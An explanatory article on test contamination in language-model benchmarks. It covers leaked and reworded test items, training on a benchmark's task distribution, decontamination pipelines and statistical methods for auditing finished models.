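# Test contamination and training on a benchmark's task distribution

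## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems that generate text and computer code. If two models both score 70% on a benchmark of mathematical word problems, what can a reader conclude about each of them?

Models with the same score on a benchmark of word problems may differ in how well they solve other problems. One developer's training data may have contained some of the test problems along with their answers. Another developer may have excluded the test problems but trained the model on thousands of others built to the same patterns. A third model may be good at word problems in general, including kinds the benchmark doesn't include. Someone who wants help with the problems in an unfamiliar physics textbook needs the third kind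 of model, but can't identify it from the score alone.

### Items, distributions and skills

A benchmark's items are its individual tasks. MMLU, a well-known benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items. Readers treat these questions as a sample of something larger, and few care about them for their own sake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this as a statistical assumption that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", so the average score on the sample estimates the average over the whole population. The benchmark distribution is the population of possible tasks from which a benchmark's creators drew its items, or could have drawn them.

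A model therefore has two accuracies, even on one benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items like them "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, gives results for a set of hard science questions. Generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty there because it includes chance variation in which questions were selected, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on all potential questions like them.

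Most readers of a benchmark score want to know about the target skill, which is roughly the ability they take the score to indicate. This skill covers a wider range of tasks than the benchmark's task distribution. For example, a benchmark of school word problems might draw on a few dozen kinds of problem, while the target skill is solving word problems of any kind. Testing a model on more items from the same few dozen kinds would not show how well it solves other kinds. Researchers who design tests use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences, says that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

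### How a language model gets its training

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that the developer chooses for a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, gives the example of training a general model further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward or a penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a computer can often check whether an attempt is right, so the reward is easy to compute.

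A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with a workspace, such as a code repository or an imitation shopping website, and an automatic verifier, whose verdict on each attempt serves as the reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, mostly use "environment" for the workspace alone and call the verifier a "grader". One of their examples is a repository with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and a suite of tests that must pass afterwards. Items in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, have roughly the same form. According to Barber and Denain, a laboratory can use the same environment and tasks either to train a model or to benchmark one, and an employee of one supplier guessed that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

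### From a shared training set to free choice

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern form of the machine learning benchmark to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to know whether the AI research it funded was making progress. The agency chose concrete problems, published data for building models, and measured the models' performance on data that had not been used to build them. A benchmark of this classical type has four parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset with a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right.

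The training and test images in such a benchmark come from the same distribution by design. MNIST entrants were supposed to train on handwritten digits, just not on the test images themselves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

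There is a proper statistical justification for this. Write f for the model, x for an item, y for its correct answer and ℓ for the penalty that the metric gives to a wrong prediction. The error on a test set of n items is the average penalty,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the quantity of interest is the expected penalty on a new draw (X, Y) from the same distribution,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

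Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together entitle a researcher to take a model's score on a test set as an estimate of its performance on the benchmark distribution. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Meeting these conditions does not justify conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark distribution.

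Researchers drew wider conclusions anyway, with some success. For years they used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, to gauge progress in image classification as a whole. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when a team built a new test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. But the order of the models hardly changed, and it held up on other image datasets too. The ranking was therefore more reliable than the scores. Its meaning was also fairly clear, because the entrants had the same training images, so a higher place suggested a better method.

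Language models have no standard training set. Each developer assembles its own, starting from huge crawls of the web and adding whatever seems useful. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) collects examples from developers' technical reports. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo mixed instruction data (requests paired with suitable answers) into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the proportions of the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing how alternatives performed on benchmarks. None of this breaks the old rule against training on the test set, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call it malpractice. But it means that a model may rank higher on a leaderboard because of a better method,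 more data, or data that happen to resemble the test.

Outsiders can seldom tell what a model was trained on, because most developers keep their pretraining data private. Of the 30 language models examined in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), only 9 had enough published information for others to judge how much their training and test data overlapped. Developers can search their own data for matches with test items and delete them, which is called decontamination. This enforces the rule against training on test items, but it does not prevent training on similar tasks.

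The other change is in what people infer from a score. An MNIST score was taken to show how well a model recognised handwritten digits. People now take a language model's score on a few hundred mathematics questions as a sign that it can reason, and buyers and policymakers then apply that conclusion to work that looks nothing like the questions. This habit has some support, because scores on different benchmarks move together. Developers now report dozens of scores per release, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) counts 40 rows of them for Qwen3.5 and 43 for Kimi K2.5. The paper arranges public scores in a table of models and benchmarks and finds it "effectively rank-2", which means that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of the table's pattern. Given five scores of a newly released model, its method predicted the model's other scores with a median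 error of 4.83 percentage points.

The correlation among benchmark scores could reflect general ability. It could also arise partly because a developer who prepares its model for one popular benchmark prepares it for the others as well, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason for caution. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which results in tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The report attributes this gap to tests that miss the complexity of real work. That is a different problem from over-preparation, but users would notice much the same effect from either, because the system would be less useful than its scores suggested.

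### Three models that score 70%

In an invented example, a benchmark consists of 200 word problems drawn from 40 types, such as two trains approaching each other or a tank that fills while it leaks. Each type has blanks for names and quantities that can be filled in 10,000 ways, so the benchmark distribution contains 400,000 problems. Before any special training, each of three models solves 40% of problems of these types and 40% of other word problems.

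Model A's training data include 100 of the 200 test items with their answers. The model reproduces those 100 answers and solves the remaining items at its old rate of 40%, which gives 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 140 correct out of 200, or 70%. Model B's training data include no test items, but they include 10,000 other problems of the 40 types, about 250 of each. This training raises the model's score to 70% on those types and doesn't improve it on others. Model C's training made it better at word problems in general, and it solves 70% of them wherever they come from.

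Two further tests distinguish the models. The first uses fresh items, meaning new tasks from the benchmark distribution written after training ended or kept secret throughout it. The second uses types of word problem not among the 40.

| Model | Relevant training | Benchmark score | Fresh items, same 40 types | New types of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of the 200 test items, with answers | 70% | 40% | 40% |
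| B | 10,000 other problems of the 40 types | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| C | Word problems in general | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A is a case of item contamination, in which the training data contain test items or their answers, verbatim or lightly altered. Model B is a case of distributional teaching to the test, in which the developer trains the model on tasks chosen from the benchmark distribution without copying or rewording the test items. Model C has the target skill. The results in B's row show shallow generalization, a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to a control benchmark, which is a different benchmark meant to measure the same skill. Here, the new types of problem serve as the control benchmark.

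Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from a score to the benchmark distribution a generalization inference, and the step from there to other relevant benchmarks an extrapolation inference. For A in the table, the generalization inference already fails, because the test data were not independent of the model. For B, only the extrapolation inference fails. The generalization inference succeeds because 70% is a good estimate of how B does on the 400,000 problems, and by the standards of MNIST nothing is wrong with B. A customer whose problems all belong to the 40 types should be as content with B as with C, so whether B's score misleads someone depends on what they took it to mean.

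Error bars do not help with either problem. Miller recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. By the usual formula, the standard error for 70% on 200 items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. A's true rate on the benchmark distribution is 40%, far outside that interval, and B's rate on new types is equally far outside it. Adding 1,800 new items of the same types would largely correct A's score, which would drop to 43% because the 100 leaked answers would count for little. B's score would stay at 70%, and the narrower interval would give readers more confidence in it.

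Actual models are unlikely to fit only one of the three cases. A model that gets 40 leaked items right and solves 62.5% of the other 160 also scores 70%. Some of that 62.5% may come from practice on the 40 types and some from wider skill. The three cases are therefore safer to treat as possible sources of a score than as three kinds of model.

Researchers have built something close to a pure model A. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of BART, a small language model of an older design, that were trained on the public test sets of nine scenarios from HELM, a collection of benchmarks with a leaderboard. On one of the nine, a question-answering test, a version with only six layers scored 99.79%, while the best of the leading models scored 50.20%. The same version scored 6.8% on a scenario outside its training. That scenario was a different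 benchmark, so the result belongs in the last column of the table, where A and B do equally badly. The researchers could rule out distributional teaching to the test because they had chosen the training data, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have done so.

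## Test items in the training data, and the checks for them

Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, describe item contamination, the problem with Model A, as a change in the training set. A careful developer trains on a corpus, D_train, that contains none of the test set. If part of the test set, D_eval, is added to the corpus, the developer trains on D_train ∪ D_eval instead. The resulting model puts too much probability on the correct answers in D_eval. On multiple-choice questions it becomes overconfident in the correct letter, and on open questions it reproduces the reference answer almost word for word.

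### How test items get in

A developer can contaminate its data without ever downloading the benchmark. Web pages quote test items, other people generate synthetic training data from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include a benchmark's evaluation splits, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models. (A split is one of the parts into which a benchmark's creators divide it, usually for training, validation and testing.)

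For some benchmarks, the solutions were public before the benchmark existed. The items in SWE-bench Verified come from bugs in public code projects, whose fixes are also public. Developers have good reasons to train on this kind of data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage in which 41% of the text was GitHub issues with the surrounding code and the patches that resolved them. NVIDIA removed matches with SWE-bench from that data. A developer that skipped this step could easily train on the answers.

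Derived datasets are harder to notice because their names differ from those of the original benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that much of the contamination it found was in existing collections such as Flan, which turns older benchmarks into instructions by pasting their fields into templates. The question and the answer matched the benchmark exactly, with template text between them. In many cases, the collections contained a complete validation or test split rather than stray items.

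### What leaked copies do to a score

To measure the effect of contamination, researchers have to add test items to the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and the model size from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so one copy made up about 0.02% of the largest model's training text, and 100 copies made up about 2%.

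With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost no problems, about as many as the clean models. At around 100 copies, the score rose sharply to its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, performance fell to that of the clean models at every level of contamination, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics that carried over.

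A more sensitive measure reacts to a single copy. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solution, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss as computing power C increased:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

The last term shrinks as C grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean text, the estimate was 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7%. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that. Taken literally, this means that one leaked copy reduces the loss more than unlimited computing power on clean text would. With 316 copies, the estimate of E(R) was 0.0347, equivalent to a probability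 of about 97% per token.

The infinite figure is somewhat doubtful because it extrapolates from five small model sizes, with one training run for each setting. The researchers also point out that it may conflict with earlier work that found models do not memorize text verbatim after training on it once. But the drop in loss is a direct measurement and doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

Loss can fall long before the score rises because the model has to write a whole solution to get a mark. If it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, and has a 99% chance at each step of staying on the memorized text, it will complete a 200-token solution about 13% of the time. At 95%, it will almost never finish. The experiments are consistent with this. The main results came from models that always wrote the most probable token. When the models sampled at random instead, at the standard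 setting, the scores of those trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of about 40, to the level of clean models. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy dropped by about 45% on short solutions and by almost 100% on 400-token solutions. A small leak may matter more on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give one letter a higher probability than the others.

More clean text weakens the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues added new text to the training data of some models, up to 16 times the original amount in total. This lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the leaked items became a smaller share of the training data. The extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the leaked items for the smallest model, and at 1 copy for a model of 93 million parameters.

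Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems similarly lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more. On altered problems that were new to all the models, the same fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 settings. The contaminated models were apparently learning something general while forgetting the solutions they had memorized, and at this size the forgetting raised the test loss more than the learning lowered it.

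These results are hard to extrapolate to current models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but current developers also train on so much text that one benchmark is a minute part of it. *Olmo 3* makes a more realistic comparison, between two runs of the same 100-billion-token training stage, one with the leaked items and one without. Removing them lowered scores substantially on DROP and SQuAD, which ask questions about passages, and on a version of MATH. It made no difference on a set of programming problems that the model could hardly solve either way. All of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, had leaked, yet the model did slightly better on it without the leak, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the one used in the test. Finding a benchmark in the training data therefore does not show that it raised the score, or by how much.

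### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest case among recent commercial models is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026. OpenAI found that the most capable models available had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The audit also found that many of the benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure is not a contamination rate, and it doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 based on how often models failed them.

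Exposure to a problem can raise a model's score, while a faulty test can lower it by rejecting a correct solution that the test's author didn't expect. If the tests accept only the repair that the project's programmers originally made, a model that remembers this repair passes, but a model that programs better and writes its own repair fails. High scores on such items would then partly reflect memory. Measuring how many points a particular model gained from exposure would require a comparison like the one in *Olmo 3*, with and without the leaked items, and only the developer can run it.

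### Searching the training data

The usual way to look for leaked items is to search for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both the test and the training data. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on translated training data, this kind of filtering became standard practice with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI looked for 13-gram overlaps for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *MiST* (2026), which describes models for cybersecurity, still applies a 13-gram filter before every stage of training.

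A smaller n makes it harder to hide a test question by editing it. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the tenth word, so changing that word hides the question from a 13-gram search. The same question contains thirteen runs of 8 words, and five of them don't include that word and still match. But shorter runs also match more text by accident. The full filter in *MiST* removed about 3.78% of the training samples, mostly synthetic texts generated from public catalogues of software flaws and attack techniques. These texts sometimes overlapped with test questions only because both mentioned the same catalogue entries. To allow for common phrases, *MultiSynt/MT* removes a document only when its matching n-grams occur fewer than 10 times in the corpus.

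The developers of Olmo 3 built a search tool called decon, which works in two phases to save time. It first samples n-grams at regular intervals in each training document and looks them up in an index of n-grams from the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it counts how many of the neighbouring n-grams on both sides also match. If the count is high enough, the developers remove the document.

The check took several attempts to get right. An early version missed SQuAD because of a preprocessing error and mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions attached to long passages. The developers solved this by matching questions, answers and passages separately, relying mainly on the questions and using the rest as supporting evidence. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they matched the full text of the answers because the labels A to D would match nearly anything.

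Decon searches for every split of a benchmark, including the training split, because the developers of Olmo 3 enlarged some of their evaluations by testing on training items. For DROP, this led them to remove more than 60,000 training examples. The DROP score fell afterwards, but the fall is hard to interpret because the model may have lost either memorized answers or ordinary practice on DROP questions. *Olmo 3* acknowledges both possibilities. Removing only the test and validation items in one run, and the training items in a separate run, could have distinguished between them.

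In *K2-Horizon*, the developers used a modified version of decon with runs of 8 and removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches were nearly exact copies, and around two thirds of the removed documents came from four datasets. The developers warn that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

NVIDIA built a more elaborate pipeline for Nemotron 3.5, partly to catch such rewordings. Its four stages are as follows.

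1. Normalization reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Candidate retrieval compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. It counts how many of the question's n-grams appear in the sample, and it measures the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Embeddings can match a paraphrase, but they also respond to mere similarity of style.
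3. Verification passes the closest pairs to a language model acting as judge. The judge decides whether the sample is a copy or paraphrase of the question, leaks its answer or its method, or only resembles it in style, and how serious the problem is.
4. Removal deletes samples that the judge considers severely contaminated.

NVIDIA ran this check on its post-training data (for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) against 30 benchmarks. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, including 5,878 reinforcement learning samples. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of all those checked, so a tiny fraction of the training data can affect a noticeable fraction of the tests. Only about 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were severe cases, and a filter based on similarity alone would have had to discard many harmless samples or keep more harmful ones.

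To test the pipeline, NVIDIA generated over 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The alterations ranged from typing errors and cropping to paraphrases, translations and abstract restatements. NVIDIA mixed the altered questions with a similar number of other texts from the same subject areas. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and it wrongly flagged one of the other texts.

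This is much better than n-gram matching could do on translations, but the pipeline still missed between an eighth and a fifth of the planted items. The real miss rate could be higher or lower, depending on how people reword test questions. The near-perfect result on distractors means the pipeline leaves other tasks in the same subject alone, as its designers intended.

A search like this also protects developers, who use benchmark scores to monitor training and to choose which version of a model to release. NVIDIA notes that inflated scores may lead a developer to choose a worse model.

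### Testing the finished model

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so researchers have looked for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Most of these methods need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version takes a low average loss on the text as a sign that the model was trained on it. Min-K% refines this by using only the tokens the model found least likely, since unfamiliar text tends to contain a few very unlikely ones. The Zlib ratio compares the model's loss with the text's size after compression by a standard program, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorized just because it is predictable.

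The weakness of these comparisons is that a lot of text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it, and training on a single example only slightly changes how well the model predicts it. This difference shrinks as models grow.

Sun and colleagues try to distinguish easy items from memorized ones by comparing several copies of a model, each trained on the same data in a different order. The order should hardly matter for an answer learned from many related examples, but a memorized answer depends more on when it appeared in training. An item is therefore suspect if the copies are confident on average but their confidence varies a lot. For answers above a chosen level of confidence, they estimate the true probability by multiplying the inflated one by 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the correct answer's probability across copies. The method needs several complete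 training runs, so it suits a developer, or a researcher fine-tuning a small model, far better than an outside auditor.

Oren and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2023, based on the order of the items in the published test file. If the items are in no meaningful order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published sequence a higher probability than other sequences. The auditor computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole published sequence and compares it with the probabilities for random shufflings of the same items. If the model never saw the file, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the published order will have a higher probability than all of 99 shufflings. Because every sequence contains the same items, their difficulty and style don't bias the comparison. But the test only works if the model was trained on the items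 in their published order, so it would miss items that entered the training data one at a time or were shuffled first.

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items instead of judging each one individually. The auditor needs a suspect set, such as the benchmark, and a reference set from the same distribution that the model was certainly not trained on. The auditor computes several membership scores for every item in both sets and uses half of the items to learn how best to combine the scores. A statistical test on the other half then checks whether the combined scores show stronger signs of training on the suspect items than on the reference items.

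Pooling many items makes a small shift much easier to detect. Suppose training shifts the combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation, d = 0.1. With n items on each side, the test statistic is roughly d · √(n/2). For 20 items that is 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. For 1,000 items it is 2.2, and chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 80 attempts. A shift of the same size from any other cause gives the same result, so if the suspect items are slightly easier than the reference items, the test can wrongly indicate training.

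Since a suitable reference set is hard to find, post-hoc dataset inference generates one. The auditor cuts the suspect texts into snippets, trains a small language model on some of them, and uses it to write new endings for the rest. These artificial endings are the reference set, to be compared with the real endings. A classifier can usually tell the two sets apart to some extent from the wording alone. If it does better when it also receives the audited model's membership scores, the audited model probably trained on the real texts.

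CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no reference set. Its developers, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the fact that language models usually predict a text better after seeing similar examples in the prompt. A model that already knows the dataset has little to gain from such examples, and they may even disrupt its recall. For each item x, CoDeC measures the average log-probability of its tokens with and without another item from the same dataset in front:

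Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it.

The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning the example made the prediction worse. The method takes two passes through the model per item, and about 100 items are enough for a stable result.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data. They measured how well it and three other methods distinguished datasets in each model's training corpus from material published after its training ended. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the Zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss.

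That margin is striking, but the seen and unseen datasets were different kinds of text from different sources, which made them easier to tell apart. A benchmark auditor often needs to know whether a model trained on the test split or only on the very similar training split. In another of the team's experiments, fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also produced high scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore warn that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, since training on closely related data can also produce one.

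### How the tests do on real models

The methods for finished models had mostly proved themselves on large, uniform text collections and on models with one simple training stage. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC to 25 open models under more realistic conditions. They used models whose training data they believed they knew, so they could mark each verdict as right or wrong. Of 335 verdicts, 201 were right, which is 60%. The study's results can be added up by method:

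| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc variant | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parts of its training collection | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three datasets | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

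CoDeC could also return "inconclusive", which counts here as not right. Some of the better figures are less impressive than they look. In the OLMo 2 row, only the GSM8K training split had been part of the training data, so a method that always answered "not trained on" would have been right 15 times out of 18, more often than either dataset inference or CoDeC.

Dataset inference did well on Pythia because the researchers had a reference set from the same distribution. On OLMo 2, they had to use a benchmark's test split as the reference for its training split. The method correctly flagged the GSM8K training split, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP in all three sizes of the model. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the splits differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the test picked up those differences. This is plausible given how sensitive the test is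 to small shifts. However, the explanation assumes that the list of OLMo 2's training data is complete, which is somewhat uncertain because researchers working on the next Olmo model found DROP items inside Flan.

It also failed to flag any of the seven medical models on the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a medical examination benchmark, though all of them had trained on it, according to the study. In the Polish tests, the available splits were small, with about 1,150 to 1,600 examples in two of the datasets, and dataset inference often failed to detect training on them.

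The post-hoc variant did poorly with 2,000 documents because the small model that writes the artificial endings was too weak to imitate the real ones. A classifier could tell real from artificial by the wording alone, with an AUC mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, which left little for the membership scores to add. When the researchers repeated the test with a generator trained on nearly the whole of each text collection, the AUC from wording alone fell to around 0.55, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Benchmarks contain far less text than that, so the improvement is of little use to someone auditing one.

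CoDeC flagged every part of Pythia's text collection, including the parts held out from training, so it was right exactly half the time. In OLMo 2, its scores still differed between broad groups of data. Pretraining sources scored highest on average, followed by datasets used in later training and then by benchmarks used only for evaluation. But the groups overlapped, and scores for the same benchmark tended to fall as the model got larger. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers, rather than to certify a single result.

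Their study also has limits. They ran the methods with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. They also tried dataset inference and CoDeC on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data are not fully public. Most of the model families triggered at least some of the tests. Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on the GSM8K training split. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on that split, but they can't confirm it without Google's records.

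## Reworded and equivalent items

Anyone searching for leaked test items needs a rule for what counts as the same item. Exact copies clearly count, but a training problem can also share only a test problem's meaning, solution method or topic. As the similarity weakens, the training problem at some point becomes a different item from the benchmark distribution.

The pairs below run roughly from the closest to the most distant. All but the last come from real benchmarks and real training data.

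| Relation | Test item | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11? | How many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11? |
| Translation | A Python function for the volume of a sphere | The same function in C |
| Changed numbers | Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. What do their ages add up to now? | Diane is 16. When she turns 30, she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. What do their ages add up to now? |
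| Same algorithm, another story | Find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string | Find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers |
| More general problem | Count the triangles you can cut from a polygonal cake, using only corners already chosen | The same, but you may choose up to y more corners |
| Same type | A murder mystery with two suspects | Another mystery, with new suspects and clues |

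Nearly everyone would agree that the two questions about multiples of 11 are the same item. The Emil and Diane problems are a less clear case. Their answers differ (50 and 47), so a memorized answer would be wrong, but the steps are identical. Writers on school testing call near-copies like this "clone items". In the binary string problem, the training solution works once the solver replaces every 0 with 1 and every 1 with −1, and spotting that replacement is arguably most of the difficulty. The test item about the cake is the y = 0 case of the general problem.

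### Training on rephrased test sets

Concern about such items goes back largely to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword each test item, checked the result with the usual kind of string-matching filter, and tried again if the filter caught it. They then trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two open models from Meta, on the reworded test sets.

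After training on reworded test items, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. In samples from MMLU and HumanEval, a search for matching ten-word sequences found none of the rewordings.

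The gain generally shrank as the training items differed more from the originals. The smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.5% on MMLU after training on items with only the questions reworded, and 82.0% when the answer options were reworded too. On HumanEval, the larger CodeLlama scored only 48.2% after training on solutions translated into C, although it scored 67.1% after training on a mixture of five other programming languages.

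One large gap in these experiments is that every test item had a reworded counterpart in the training data, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models had learned particular answers or had become better at that type of problem. Distinguishing the two would have required test items with no counterpart.

Yang and colleagues also found rewordings that nobody had planted. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated, contained counterparts of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. MATH's official training set contained counterparts of 79 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems, including the one about multiples of 11. Yang and colleagues argued that developers should treat rephrased items as contamination, but they left cases like Emil and Diane as an open question.

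Reworded test items can enter training data by accident without the developers noticing. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the report on the model Soofi S, discloses that the developers' data pipeline selected parts of a dataset by name. The evaluation set of GPQA, a science benchmark, was labeled "train", so the pipeline turned it into paraphrased training questions. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and would have investigated a sudden jump on one benchmark, but they saw none because the diluted paraphrases raised the score slowly, much as real improvement would have.

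### Where an item ends

One way to draw the border is by an item's origin. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes asking whether the item would still have reached the training data if the benchmark's creators had kept the benchmark secret. If not, the case is direct contamination, even if the item was paraphrased or translated. The Soofi S case clearly qualifies. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, draws a similar line in practice. It counts a training example as contaminated if the example matches a test item in both meaning and what is being tested, and it does not count related examples that someone wrote independently.

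Whether a training item was derived from a test item or written independently matters for judging a developer's conduct, but it doesn't affect what the model learns. Programmers have been writing functions for the volume of a sphere for decades without knowing of the benchmark that now includes this task. Training on one of these functions gives a model the same practice as training on a translation of the test item.

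Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The definition applies whether or not anyone copied anything. A more general problem counts because its solution covers the test item, but a simpler problem that solves only part of the test item doesn't.

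This definition is hard to apply because what "suffices" depends on the learner. A strong model that has learned to find the largest sum in a list may see at once how to handle the binary string, while a weak one may not. The definition also gives odd results for very uniform benchmarks. In the invented benchmark of 40 types of word problem, problems of the same type differ only in names and quantities, so all 10,000 problems Model B trained on are semantic duplicates of test items, even though its developer didn't copy or reword any test items. For such a benchmark, training on the task distribution is almost the same as training on duplicates of test items. The two differ much more for a benchmark of varied programming contests, where most problems require a different idea.

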